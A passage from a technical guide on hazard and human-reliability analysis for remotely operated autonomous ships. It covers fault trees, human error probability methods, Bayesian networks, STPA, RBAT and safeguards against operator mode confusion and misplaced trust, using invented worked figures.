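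The teams did not apply the rule consistently. In Part 1, overreliance by the crews of other vessels is a basic event, although it is as much a matter of degree as overreliance by the operator. In Part 2, one basic event is an operator who notices the automation's failure but cannot analyse the situation correctly, which amounts to a loss of comprehension. This wording works better as an event because it describes a task that the operator either completes or does not.

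Stopping here is sensible, but the correlation remains. An operator whose overreliance keeps them in the cabin when communication fails will probably stay there when the collision alarm sounds, and any estimate of human failure has to allow for this. The diagram alone shows two separate events, so the analyst should keep the list of causes with the tree and check it for any cause that appears under more than one event. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas also identify scenarios that affect both the ship's navigation system and the ROC, and represent them consistently across the tree. This shows shared causes even when there are no data to quantify them.

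### Signs of a bad tree

Many faults become obvious when the analyst reads a cut set as a story, from the first event to the accident. If no plausible sequence connects the events, a gate is probably wrong. Other signs include:

- **An event that nobody could answer with yes or no.** "Operator has not identified the crossing vessel at 3 miles" is either true or false, but "poor situational awareness" is not.
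- **An event under an OR gate that could not cause the event above it alone.** It is often a failed safeguard that belongs under an AND gate.
- **Events under an AND gate that share a person, a sensor or a power supply.** The analyst should add the shared item to the tree as a separate event.
- **One event under two names.** A flat battery in the portable alarm could defeat the operator both in communication and in last-minute avoidance. If its probability is 0.01, counting it as two independent events gives 0.0001, although the battery has to go flat only once.
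- **A large jump between levels.** A branch that goes straight from "collision" to "fatigue" leaves out what the tired person did or failed to do, so nobody can tell which safeguard should have caught it.
- **An operator who can only fail to act.** The tree then has no place for the one who cancels a sound turn, and adding more detail to the existing branches will not reveal the omission.

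## Estimating the probability of human failure

The override calculation used invented probabilities of 0.1 that the operator fails to rescue the ship and 0.005 that the operator makes a harmful override. To replace them, an analyst needs a human error probability (HEP) for each, which is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task when called on to do it. If operators miss 3 alarms in every 100, their HEP for noticing an alarm is 0.03. The methods for estimating HEPs, known together as human reliability analysis, come mostly from nuclear power, and researchers disagree about whether to use them on autonomous ships.

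### The dispute over numbers

Øie and colleagues left probabilities out of the SAFEMASS fault trees because there were no valid data for the events in them, and because they did not think expert judgement would give reliable estimates. The second reason matters more, because expert judgement often substitutes for missing data. A retired captain who has watched many officers at work can estimate how often they overlook a radar echo. But in 2019 hardly anybody had seen a crew leave a cargo ship's bridge empty for ten days, so the captain would have had no experience to draw on.

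The European Maritime Safety Agency takes a similar position. Its Risk-Based Assessment Tool for autonomous ships, described in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025), rates risk qualitatively. The rating depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, how effective the safeguards are and how exposed the ship is to the conditions that make the accident possible.

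One argument for estimating the probability is that an owner who counts the operator as a safeguard has already assumed that the operator usually succeeds. Writing this down as a human error probability (HEP) of 0.1 at least lets others challenge it. Cheng and colleagues add that designers can use a model with probabilities to find the conditions in which a takeover is most likely to fail, and so decide what to change.

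Liu and Che cite a study by Guo and colleagues, who found that a ship's failure probability was most sensitive to "the failure of the remote supervisor's intervention". Both sides could use this finding. If the supervisor's intervention matters most, an analysis that leaves it out misses the main issue, but the result of an analysis that includes it depends most on a figure based on very little data.

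The debate over how to estimate human error probabilities (HEPs) predates autonomous ships. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran a research programme to find out which methods of obtaining HEPs were practical, acceptable and useful, and published procedures for using expert judgement. Experts could observe operators at nuclear plants, which is harder to do for autonomous ships.

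### From a task to a probability

The analyst begins with a task analysis, which lists the steps the operator has to take. Each step gets a nominal human error probability (HEP), the value for ordinary conditions. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) uses 0.003 as a general value for leaving out a step or carrying it out wrongly. The analyst then raises or lowers the nominal value for conditions such as time pressure, display quality and operator training.

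The next table does this for the operator of the bulk carrier in the night-time crossing. All its figures are invented.

| Step | Nominal HEP | Adjustment | Adjusted HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.001 | × 5 for a noisy engine room | 0.005 |
| Judge whether the vessels will pass clear | 0.01 | × 5 for time pressure, × 2 for a display that omits the predicted speed | 0.1 |
| Take control and turn | 0.003 | × 3 for lack of recent practice | 0.009 |

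The operator fails if any step fails:

*HEP for the whole task = 1 − (0.995 × 0.9 × 0.991) ≈ 0.11*

Nearly all of the 0.11 total comes from the second step. A better display would remove the factor of 2 and lower the total to about 0.06. An alarm early enough to remove the time pressure would lower it to about 0.03. A quieter alarm environment would hardly change it. This comparison is more useful than the total, provided the multipliers are roughly right relative to one another.

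Analysts can easily count the same problem twice by mistake, for instance by multiplying once for time pressure and again for the stress it causes. They can also make the mistake of dividing a task into more steps without lowering the HEP for each one. Cheng and colleagues compare earlier analyses of autonomous ships, one of which lists 22 possible human errors and another 190. If each error had a HEP of 0.003, the chance of at least one would be about 6 per cent on the shorter list and 43 per cent on the longer one. The two lists cover different operations, but an analyst could produce a similar gap for a single task just by dividing it into more steps.

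The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), described in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, arranges the steps of a task in a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. SPAR-H, a shorter method for nuclear plants, separates diagnosis from action. Under the NRC guidance for SPAR-H, the analyst rates the conditions, adjusts the human error probability, allows for dependence and finally applies a minimum to prevent an implausibly small result.

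Petro-HRA comes from the offshore petroleum industry and, as Neurohr and colleagues note, concentrates on what people do after something has started to go wrong. This is closer to the situation of an operator called to the bridge than a task like a routine valve check in a power plant is.

In SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Method, experts weight the conditions that matter for a task and rate how favourable each one is. The result is an index, which the analyst converts into a probability:

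*log(HEP) = a × index + b*

Two tasks with known HEPs are enough to calculate a and b. If a task with an index of 8 has a HEP of 0.001 and one with an index of 2 has a HEP of 0.1, a task with an index of 5 has an estimated HEP of 0.01. For remote operation, it is difficult to find two tasks with known HEPs.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

The bulk carrier has two bridge operators, and the second is supposed to respond if the first does not. If each fails with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. But their failures may not be independent, because they have had the same training, carry the same type of alarm and have watched the same software succeed for months. Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021) define dependency as the impact of one human action's success or failure on later actions.

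THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the HEP of the second operator considered alone. In the last two columns, the first operator is assumed to have the same HEP.

| Dependence | Chance that the second operator fails once the first has | Both fail, N = 0.1 | Both fail, N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.0145 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
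| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

At high dependence, a double failure is more than five times as likely as it would be if the two operators were independent. Better training also does less to prevent double failures. Cutting each operator's HEP from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a double failure 100 times rarer if the operators are independent, but only about 11 times rarer at high dependence.

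Swain and Guttmann let the analyst choose the level of dependence but give some guidance. Dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they belong to the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should take the higher one. For the two bridge operators, "high" seems a sensible starting point. An off-duty operator who has just slept might justify "moderate", but only if already awake.

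Dependence matters just as much when one person performs several tasks. In an example from the handbook, a technician uses test equipment to adjust three instruments, and sets it up wrongly in 1 case in 100. Swain and Guttmann judge that the technician would become suspicious at the second instrument nine times out of ten, so all three end up wrong in 1 case in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, each with a HEP of 0.01, the probability would be 1 in 1,000,000. An operator in a ROC who copies one wrong alarm setting to three ships could make the same kind of error.

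Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas by judgement rather than from measurements. They first considered a logarithmic scale, which made double failures look too rare, and a scale in equal quarters, which made even low dependence look too serious. They settled on points about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from N to 1 because these gave believable answers. They called these values interim and told analysts to use real data whenever there are any. The formulas assume that a failure never makes the next one less likely, although an operator who has just had a fright may well be more careful for the rest of the watch. The formulas also link only human failures to each other, so a wrong override that disables the automation still needs its own event in the fault tree.

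### Bayesian networks

The SAFEMASS teams stopped their fault trees where causes such as overreliance became too correlated to treat as separate yes-or-no events. A Bayesian network can include such causes. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table giving the probability of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. For example, trust can be low, medium or high, and can influence several of the operator's actions at once.

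In an example with invented figures, an operator receives two calls in one watch, the first because communication has failed and the second because a collision is close. The operator's trust is too high in 20 per cent of watches. In those watches the operator ignores each call with a probability of 0.4, and in the others with a probability of 0.025.

*Ignores one call: (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.1*

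*Ignores both calls: (0.2 × 0.4²) + (0.8 × 0.025²) ≈ 0.033*

Treating the calls as independent would give a probability of 0.01 that the operator ignores both. Once the operator has ignored the first call, the chance of ignoring the second is about 0.33, which falls between THERP's moderate and high levels. The dependence follows from the shared cause, so the analyst does not have to pick a level. The network can also be used to infer trust from behaviour. An operator who has ignored one call has a 0.8 probability of being in the high-trust group.

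This method requires many probabilities. A variable with five influences needs 32 rows in its probability table if each influence has two states, and 243 if each has three. Without data, experts have to fill in every row, so the objection from Øie and colleagues applies here too.

### Studies of operators on autonomous ships

Several studies have relied mainly on experts. *A probabilistic model of human error assessment for autonomous cargo ships* (2020) and its conference version, *Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships*, deal with ships that have no crew on board. The researchers worked through what a shore operator does in an emergency, arranged the possible errors in a THERP event tree, and built a Bayesian network from it. Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of human machine interface operational errors*, used SLIM, with fuzzy sets to represent the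 uncertainty in the ratings. According to Cheng and colleagues, the probabilities in both projects came from expert judgement. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* also uses expert opinion, but to identify the errors that the quantitative model then assesses. The sequences of errors in such studies are useful to analysts building a model, but the probabilities deserve less confidence because few of the experts can have seen the job done.

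In Liu and Che's fault tree, the probabilities of most human mistakes come from CREAM, a general method of human reliability analysis, and those of equipment failures come from earlier studies. Liu and Che assumed the probability of skipping a task at normal workload, 0.0001, and the figures for how workload changes behaviour. These assumptions raise the probability of not checking the situation with other people from 0.0001 to 0.72 when the operator is steering by hand.

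Liu and Che also assume the order in which an overloaded operator drops tasks. When they tried a better order, the probability that the ship fails to avoid a collision fell from 0.050 to 0.029, which is a good reason to train operators in what to drop first. Anyone who reuses the inputs should check them for consistency, because the probability that the ship fails to raise an alert after collecting the data is 0.0316 in the text but 0.00001 in the table of inputs.

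Cheng and colleagues come closest to answering the complaint about missing data. They built a Bayesian network from the NTNU ferry experiment and took its probabilities from what the 32 participants did in the simulator or said in interviews. The table shows how often participants took over too late.

| Situation | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, 20 seconds available | 0% | 25% |
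| Three ferries, 20 seconds available | 25% | 100% |
| One or three ferries, 60 seconds available | 0% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the participant to take control in time and while the ferry was still a safe distance from both other boats. By this standard, the network gives a probability of an adequate takeover of 0.69 with 60 seconds available and 0.20 with 20 seconds.

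The pattern is clear, but the percentages are uncertain. If the participants were spread evenly over the eight combinations of time, ferries and warning, each percentage for 20 seconds comes from only four people. Even if each operator had a 30 per cent chance of failing, all four would succeed about one time in four. The 0 and 100 per cent entries should not go into a fault tree as they stand, because they would treat failure as impossible in one case and certain in another.

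The network's four factors are boredom, task complexity, available time and warning. It does not include trust or mode confusion. In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues find that maritime research in general has done little to show how trust affects safety. The best data so far are therefore on operators who act too late, and there is no comparable figure for operators who override automation that is working properly.

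### What the numbers can support

A HEP is most useful for comparing designs and for finding which assumption matters most. In the override example, halving the harmful overrides prevents more collisions than halving the failed rescues, even if rescues fail four times as often as assumed. But if harmful overrides are only a tenth as common as assumed, halving the failed rescues prevents more. An owner who can afford only one set of trials should therefore measure overrides first, and can decide this without knowing either figure accurately.

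The same calculation cannot prove that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. That would require accurate values for the HEPs, the rate of dangerous encounters and the reliability of the automation. Swain and Guttmann were cautious even about nuclear plants, where they expected their figures to be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". An approver who receives a collision probability with no range should ask how much it changes when the least certain HEP is multiplied or divided by three.

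Simulator trials can narrow that range, but small HEPs need many trials. If operators complete a number of independent trials without a single failure, the highest HEP that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

*highest HEP = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)*

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible HEP |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
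| 600 | 0.005 |

Running 10 encounters with each of 30 people gives 300 trials, but these are weaker evidence than one trial from each of 300 people, because a person who trusts the automation too much may do so in all 10 encounters.

Trials can also correct expert judgement gradually instead of replacing it. Suppose experts put a HEP at 0.1, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of 10 trials with 1 failure. If operators then fail in 6 of 30 simulator trials, the combined estimate is (1 + 6) ÷ (10 + 30), or about 0.18. After 300 trials, the original opinion would have little effect on the estimate. This is a reasonable answer to Øie and colleagues' objection, as long as the analyst reports how much of the estimate still comes from opinion.

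To measure harmful overrides, the trials must include encounters in which the automation is right but looks wrong to the operator. They should also give operators only as much time to respond as they would have with the ship in service. Even then, operators will probably be more attentive in a trial than on an ordinary night. Once a ship is in service, the owner can check the estimates against its alarm log, which should record how many calls the operators answered and how long they took.

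## Checking for hazards that workshops and fault trees miss

Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken. Suppose the automation in the night-time crossing slows the ship from 15 knots to 8 so that the smaller vessel can pass ahead. The ship is 2 nautical miles from the point where the tracks cross and will get there in 15 minutes, 3 minutes after the smaller vessel. Six minutes later the operator, now on the bridge, agrees with the plan but takes manual control as a precaution, intending to keep the same course and speed. But in manual mode the engine lever sets the speed, and it is still at 15 knots. The ship speeds up, averages 12 knots over the remaining 1.2 miles, and reaches the crossing point at the same moment as the smaller vessel.

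The software, lever and display all worked as designed, and the operator made a reasonable decision but wrongly believed that the low speed would carry over into manual mode. Experts in a hazard workshop might think of this case, but their guidewords start from a task that goes wrong, and here the operator completed the task correctly. The nearest event in the fault tree is an operator cancelling a sound manoeuvre, which this operator never meant to do. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues point out in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* that engineers developed the usual techniques decades ago, without such interactions in mind.

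### One command in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with how a ship is controlled rather than with failures. Analysts ask who or what controls the ship, what model of the ship's state that controller relies on, and when a command based on that model would be unsafe. The example below uses invented details to follow one command, "take manual control", through the four steps that Neurohr and colleagues summarise.

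In the first step, the analyst lists the losses the owner wants to avoid, such as deaths, damage and pollution, and then the states of the ship that could lead to them. The state that matters here is "the ship's course and speed bring it too close to another vessel".

**Step 2: control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who commands what, and what information comes back. As a table, it might look like this:

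| Link | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and display | Take control, hand back control, course, speed | Mode, alarms, traffic |
| Display and navigation software | Change of mode, the operator's orders | Planned manoeuvre, limits reached |
| Navigation software and machinery | Rudder angle, engine speed | Actual rudder angle and engine speed |

Each controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of the ship and its surroundings. The software's model is stored data, and the operator's is what they believe. Feedback keeps these models up to date. In the opening example, nothing in the right-hand column shows the operator what speed the ship will adopt after the takeover, so an analyst could spot the gap before anyone had thought of an accident.

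In step 3, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the operator may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is not needed, give it too early or too late, or hold it too long or drop it too soon. The analyst states the circumstances each time, because a command such as taking control is sometimes right.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a sensible operator might act this way. The table combines the last two steps.

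| Command | Unsafe control action | What the operator wrongly believes | How the belief could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the software in control after it has run out of solutions | The software is still avoiding the vessel | The screen shows "avoiding" both during a turn and while the software searches for one |
| Not needed | The operator takes control during a sound turn | The ship is not turning | The screen shows only the heading, which hardly changes at first |
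| Too early | The operator takes control before looking at the traffic, which stops the software's turn | The software has already given up | The alarm reads "Operator required" whether or not the software is still steering |
| Too late | The operator takes control when the vessels are 1.5 miles apart | There is still room to turn | The screen shows the distance, but not the 2-mile limit for the last effective manoeuvre |
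| Held too long | The operator leaves the bridge with the ship in manual mode | The software took over again when the alarm cleared | It does so after other kinds of alarm |
| Dropped too soon | The operator hands back control while the vessel is still close | The software will stay on the present course | The software returns to the planned route, which the screen shows only after the handover |

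Each row points to something a designer can change, either on the screen or in the mode logic. The analyst can also turn each unsafe action into a requirement. For the opening example, the requirement would be that the ship keeps its present speed after a takeover until the operator moves the lever.

The analyst must also ask why a correct command might have no effect. On *John S. McCain*, the helmsman turned the wheel, but another station had control of the steering. The command was reasonable, but the operator's mental model was again wrong.

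The closest published match to this example is by Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, who applied STPA to a remotely operated ship. They list five unsafe versions of the operator's manual control command:

- The operator does not send a necessary command, because the interface did not supply information in time.
- The interface prevents the operator from overriding the automation.
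- The operator misreads the data and sends a wrong command.
- The operator sends a wrong command because the interface is confusing.
- The operator sends the command at the wrong time, because data arrived late.

The second item is easy to overlook in a workshop, where people tend to assume that an override works. But the list has no entry for an operator keeping control too long or giving it up too soon. Each unsafe action on the list also includes its cause, so an analyst who has written late information into step 3 may not look in step 4 for the many other reasons an operator may fail to send a command. Hasbullah and Theotokatos relied on secondary data and acknowledge that this may limit the accuracy of their results.

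One of their countermeasures is to make the operator confirm critical commands before the system carries them out. This could prevent a mistaken takeover, but it also adds a step when a takeover is necessary. A countermeasure should therefore go back through step 3 like any other part of the design.

### A full analysis of a remotely controlled ship

Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a remotely controlled ship with a small crew, which fits IMO's second degree of autonomy. They analysed the whole exchange between operator, ship and ROC by combining STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the causes of human error into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, supervision and the organisation.

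Their control structure has 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback. The results were:

| | Operator as controller | Ship's system as controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Causal factors | 24 | 18 | 42 |

Sixteen of the operator's 24 causal factors concern information and equipment, such as a delayed signal or an interface that responds to another controller. The other eight come from the HFACS part of the analysis. Six are preconditions: poor physical or mental condition, limited situational awareness, lack of skill, information overload, an unstable network and adverse surroundings. The remaining two are inadequate supervision and an unfair or unclear division of tasks.

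HFACS is meant to lead analysts beyond an operator's error and its immediate cause to problems in supervision and company decisions, including staffing. In one worked example, an operator gives a collision avoidance command too late. The analysts classify this as a lapse in decision-making and trace it to a cluttered display that overloaded the operator. They trace the overload to too little simulator training and nobody monitoring the operator's workload, and trace both to a company that put throughput ahead of ROC design and fatigue management.

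The chain is a plausible illustration, not a finding from a real ROC. Neurohr and colleagues class HFACS as a retrospective method, for incidents that have already happened. Investigators can check whether training was inadequate, but an analyst working before an incident has to imagine that it was, and could just as easily imagine a different chain. The study also gives only one factor each for the upper levels, supervision and organisation, so an owner learns little about which management decisions to examine.

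A more serious gap is that the analysis does not list an operator override when no change of course or speed is needed. All four unsafe versions of the operator's command to the ship apply when a change is required. The discussion mentions an untimely override, but gives it the number that the tables use for a command that stops too soon. Hasbullah and Theotokatos do not list an unnecessary takeover either. The second of STPA's four prompts should reveal this hazard, yet two published analyses missed it or left it unclear. An analyst should write the prompt as "the operator takes control when the automation was right", which is harder to misread as "the operator gives a wrong order".

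Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on this one case, with help from four academics and a former ship's officer who now works in academia. These five experts helped to identify the hazards and causes, so they could not check them independently. The study has no trial data, and its tables do not link individual causes to individual unsafe actions. The study provides a useful list of prompts for another analyst, but it does not establish how well the combined method works.

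### Rating risk without failure probabilities

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) puts hazards in order of priority, which STPA does not do. DNV developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) between August 2020 and December 2024 to help national administrations assess preliminary designs.

The first version of the tool, described in EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), calculated risk by multiplying the frequency of a failure, the probability that recovery fails and the severity of the worst outcome. The developers dropped this formula a year later. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that software can fail because its designers overlooked a dependency, misunderstood the environment or never specified a response to some input. Nobody can reliably estimate the frequency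 of such mistakes before they are noticed.

The current version has 19 steps, which Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, set out in detail. Analysts rate three things for each scenario:

| Factor | Question | Possible answer for the night-time crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the worst credible outcome if nothing stops it? | Collision, with deaths on the smaller vessel |
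| Exposure | How much of the time are the dangerous conditions present? | Other ships are nearby for 8 per cent of the passage |
| Effectiveness of mitigation | What could still prevent the accident, independently of whatever failed? | An automatic fallback, and an operator called by an alarm |

Exposure is low if the conditions are present for less than 1 per cent of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, medium from 1 to 10 per cent, and high above that. The scale comes from a safety standard for cars. Exposure is easier to estimate than a failure rate, because an owner can measure traffic along a route before the ship is built.

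The result depends on how the analyst divides the voyage. Suppose the SAFEMASS bulk carrier spends 20 of its 240 hours at sea in busy waters. If the analyst treats the whole sea passage as one phase, busy waters take up about 8 per cent of it, so exposure to traffic is medium. If the busy waters count as a separate phase, exposure there is high. Kvinnesland and colleagues tell analysts to choose the phase or operation in which the worst outcome is most likely, but this only helps if the description of the operation separates busy waters such as the Channel from the open ocean.

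To find the scenarios, analysts apply eight guidewords to each function. The guidewords resemble STPA's four prompts, with additions such as "too much/too little" and "not followed/rejected". Pairing each guideword with each of six types of cause gives 48 combinations per function. Few analysts could work through all of them, so the method allows them to merge scenarios that have the same outcome and mitigation, and to set aside any that don't affect safety, provided they record the reason.

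### How RBAT deals with the ROC

In RBAT, the operator in a ROC appears mainly as a mitigation. Under active supervision, the operator watches continuously and can step in at any time. Under passive supervision, the operator is available and responds when the system sends an alert. An analyst should therefore give passive supervision no credit against a silent failure, which triggers no alert. A later step tests what happens when one operator supervises two vessels that enter demanding phases at the same time.

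Analysts do not count an operator's failure to activate a mitigation as a cause of the unsafe condition, but allow for it when they rate the mitigation. They use "operator failure" as a cause only where a person performs the function in normal operation, such as planning the voyage or changing the settings during it. Although this keeps the analysis tidy, it can hide the risk that an operator overrides a sound turn, because someone who appears only as a mitigation can be more or less effective but has no obvious way to make things worse.

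An analyst can get around this within the method in two ways. The first is to apply strictly the requirement from Kvinnesland and colleagues that no mitigation be impaired by another already in effect. An analyst who does so will notice that an override that disables the automatic fallback breaks this rule. The second is to enter "take manual control" as a separate function, performed by the operator. Applying the guideword "provided when not required" to that function then identifies the unnecessary takeover.

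In *RBAT Part 3 Final Report*, Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker (2024) list as a strength that the tool needs no estimates of how often failures occur. The drawback is that two designs with the same severity, exposure and mitigation receive the same rating, even if one has much more reliable software. An analyst can count reliability in a design's favour by making a credible argument for it, but this means that owners who have invested in better software again face the problem of estimating how often it fails.

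### Matching methods to sources of hazard

Analyses of different ships repeat much of the same work, because one ROC looks a good deal like another. Neurohr and colleagues therefore propose a database of hazards that owners could reuse. An analyst would start from the entries for a similar operation, such as taking over a ship at a harbour entrance, and add new findings in a general form afterwards. The entries fall into four groups by source:

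- **Data communication**, such as a single data link with no backup.
- **The human-machine interface**, such as a broken display.
- **The human operator**, such as an operator who misreads data or has never steered with a joystick.
- **Limits of the design**, where everything works but is not good enough. A screen that gives no clear warning that its data are old belongs here.

The last group, which the car industry calls "safety of the intended functionality", covers the kind of accident described at the start of this section. It overlaps with the other groups. A cluttered screen, for example, is both an interface problem and a design limitation.

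Neurohr and colleagues then judged which methods could supply entries for each group. The table shows part of their result. "Yes" means the method covers the source by design or somebody has extended it to do so, and "no" means nobody had yet applied the method to that source.

| Method | Data communication | Interface | Operator | Limits of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
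| Fault tree analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RBAT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FRAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SHERPA | No | No | Yes | No |
| THERP, SLIM, Petro-HRA | No | No | Yes | No |

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, models how people and systems normally work and how small everyday variations can combine into an accident. Neurohr and colleagues recommend either STPA with suitable extensions or a technical method paired with a human factors method, such as RBAT with FRAM. Either choice covers all four columns.

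The table is a preliminary expert judgement and does not rate how well a method covers each source. Fault trees get four yeses, for example, although the SAFEMASS teams could not fit trust or situational awareness into theirs. The "no" for RBAT is harsh, because RBAT has a category for operator failures. However, analysts need another method to find out why an operator would fail.

The database is still a concept, and its first entries would have to come from the analysis of a real ROC. It could save time, but it could also steer analysts towards the hazards it already lists, as a hazard log filled in before a workshop can. Analysts could reduce this risk by searching for hazards first and opening the database afterwards.

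### A comparison from mining

There is little evidence on how these methods compare in use. A review cited by Neurohr and colleagues found that, among the studies it evaluated, only those using STPA explicitly considered communication between ship and ROC. This finding shows which method researchers chose, but it is little evidence of how many hazards the other methods would have found.

The mining study by Hassall and colleagues at the University of Queensland is a more direct test. In 2021, they held three one-day workshops on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and remotely controlled processing plants. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each. Every group tried four techniques for about 75 minutes each:

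- HAZID.
- Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which works through the ways each component can fail.
- Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), in which the group considers how people might really respond, for instance by guessing, copying a colleague or putting the task off.
- STPA.

Participants rated each technique on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Technique | Easy to learn | Effective overall |
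|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The effectiveness scores are too close to separate the techniques. They differ by at most 0.26 points and come from at most 17 people, because the follow-up survey from the haul truck workshop is missing. They also measure participants' opinions, not how many real hazards each technique found. Hassall and colleagues report that all four techniques produced similar information, which is a useful check on the claim that STPA finds what workshops miss. However, 75 minutes may be too short for a method that begins with a diagram, and STPA came last each day, when the group was tired but had already discussed the same operation three times.

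The comments are more informative than the scores. Participants found HAZID familiar but noted that it depends on people who know what has gone wrong before, which is a weakness for a new kind of system. The STPA diagram took time to draw, but looking for unsafe interactions was then fairly straightforward. One participant said drawing the diagram helped the team agree on how the system worked. SAfER raised questions about people's decisions that the other techniques did not, but no group finished it. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single technique was enough and suggested combining parts of several.

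### What STPA costs

The first drawback is the time the analysis takes. The single command above produced six unsafe control actions. Ten such commands would produce 60, and with three loss scenarios for each action, the team would have 180 scenarios to discuss. At 10 minutes each, that is 30 hours, or about four working days. The first SAFEMASS workshop covered 57 rows in two days.

STPA also does not rank the scenarios it finds, so a missing backup for the data link and a slightly confusing icon appear in the same list. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study and suggest adding data from simulations. Until such data exist, a team can sort the scenarios with RBAT's three ratings.

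Finally, the result depends on the analyst. The two published analyses of operators' commands used the same four prompts but produced different lists, largely because their diagrams differed. If the analyst leaves out the second remote crew that takes over when the first is overloaded, none of the prompts will help the analyst see that both crews might think they have control. Someone who works with the system should check the diagram before the analyst starts looking for unsafe actions.

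### Which combination suits which stage

| Stage | Combination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early concept | A simple control diagram, then a HAZID | The diagram gives everyone the same picture, and the workshop covers a lot of ground quickly |
| Preliminary design | RBAT for every automated function, STPA for the commands that transfer control | RBAT shows which functions matter most, and STPA examines the places where operator and software can disagree |
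| Detailed design | STPA for the remaining critical commands, a fault tree for the worst accident, and SHERPA or FRAM for the operator's tasks | The team now knows the displays and modes in enough detail to find flaws in them |
| Change after approval | A revised diagram, then STPA for the commands affected | A second ship in the ROC, for example, adds new links and new ways to confuse them |

The methods work better if the results of one feed into the next. An unsafe control action works well as a basic event in a fault tree because the operator either gave the command in those circumstances or did not. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas similarly use STPA and fault trees in parallel. The analyst can also take the loss scenarios back to the workshop group and ask whether an operator would hold the beliefs assumed in them.

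Few projects will have time for all of this. An owner who has only one day for STPA should spend it on taking control and handing it back. A morning is enough to draw the diagram and check it with an operator, and the afternoon is enough to work through some 20 scenarios at about 10 minutes each.

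## Choosing safeguards and showing that they work

After listing the hazards, the owner decides what to change and shows an approver that the change works. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the owner should first try to remove a hazard through design, and mitigate only what remains. For the ship that sped up when its operator took manual control, holding the present speed during the switch would remove the hazard, while a warning about the engine lever would only mitigate it. For the same reason, deleting an operating mode that nobody needs is better than explaining it on a screen.

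### Matching the safeguard to the failure

Most other safeguards help mainly with one of the three human failures, and each has a drawback.

| Failure | Safeguard | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lost situational awareness | Earlier alarms | More false alarms |
| Lost situational awareness | A display built for quick takeover | The operator may stop checking the radar and the window |
| Lost situational awareness | A limit on ships per operator | More handovers between operators |
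| Mode confusion | One mode display, always in the same place | If it is wrong, it misleads everybody |
| Mode confusion | A handover that the operator must acknowledge | A slower takeover |
| Mode confusion | An announcement of every mode change | More messages to read |
| Misplaced trust | Training on what the automation cannot do | Out of date after a software update |
| Misplaced trust | A display that explains the automation's plan | It may make a bad plan convincing |
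| Misplaced trust | Alarm priorities | The alarm that matters may have low priority |

A takeover display should fit what the operator needs in the first minute onto one screen. In the night-time crossing, it should show the other vessel, the predicted passing distance, what the ship is already doing, and the minutes left before the last effective manoeuvre. In a ROC, the display should also show something the software has not interpreted, such as the raw camera picture. Øie and colleagues point out that remote operators largely depend on the same data as the software, so they can help identify an object only if they can make sense of information that the software cannot.

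A simple calculation helps to set the number of ships per operator. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three ships, two or more need it at once about 0.7 per cent of the time, or 5 hours in a 30-day month. With six ships, this rises more than fourfold, to 3.3 per cent, or 24 hours. Ships that enter the same busy strait together would need attention at the same time more often than this. Øie and colleagues also recommend a strict limit on how many ships an operator may steer by hand at the same time.

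An acknowledged handover could work like this:

1. The operator asks for control.
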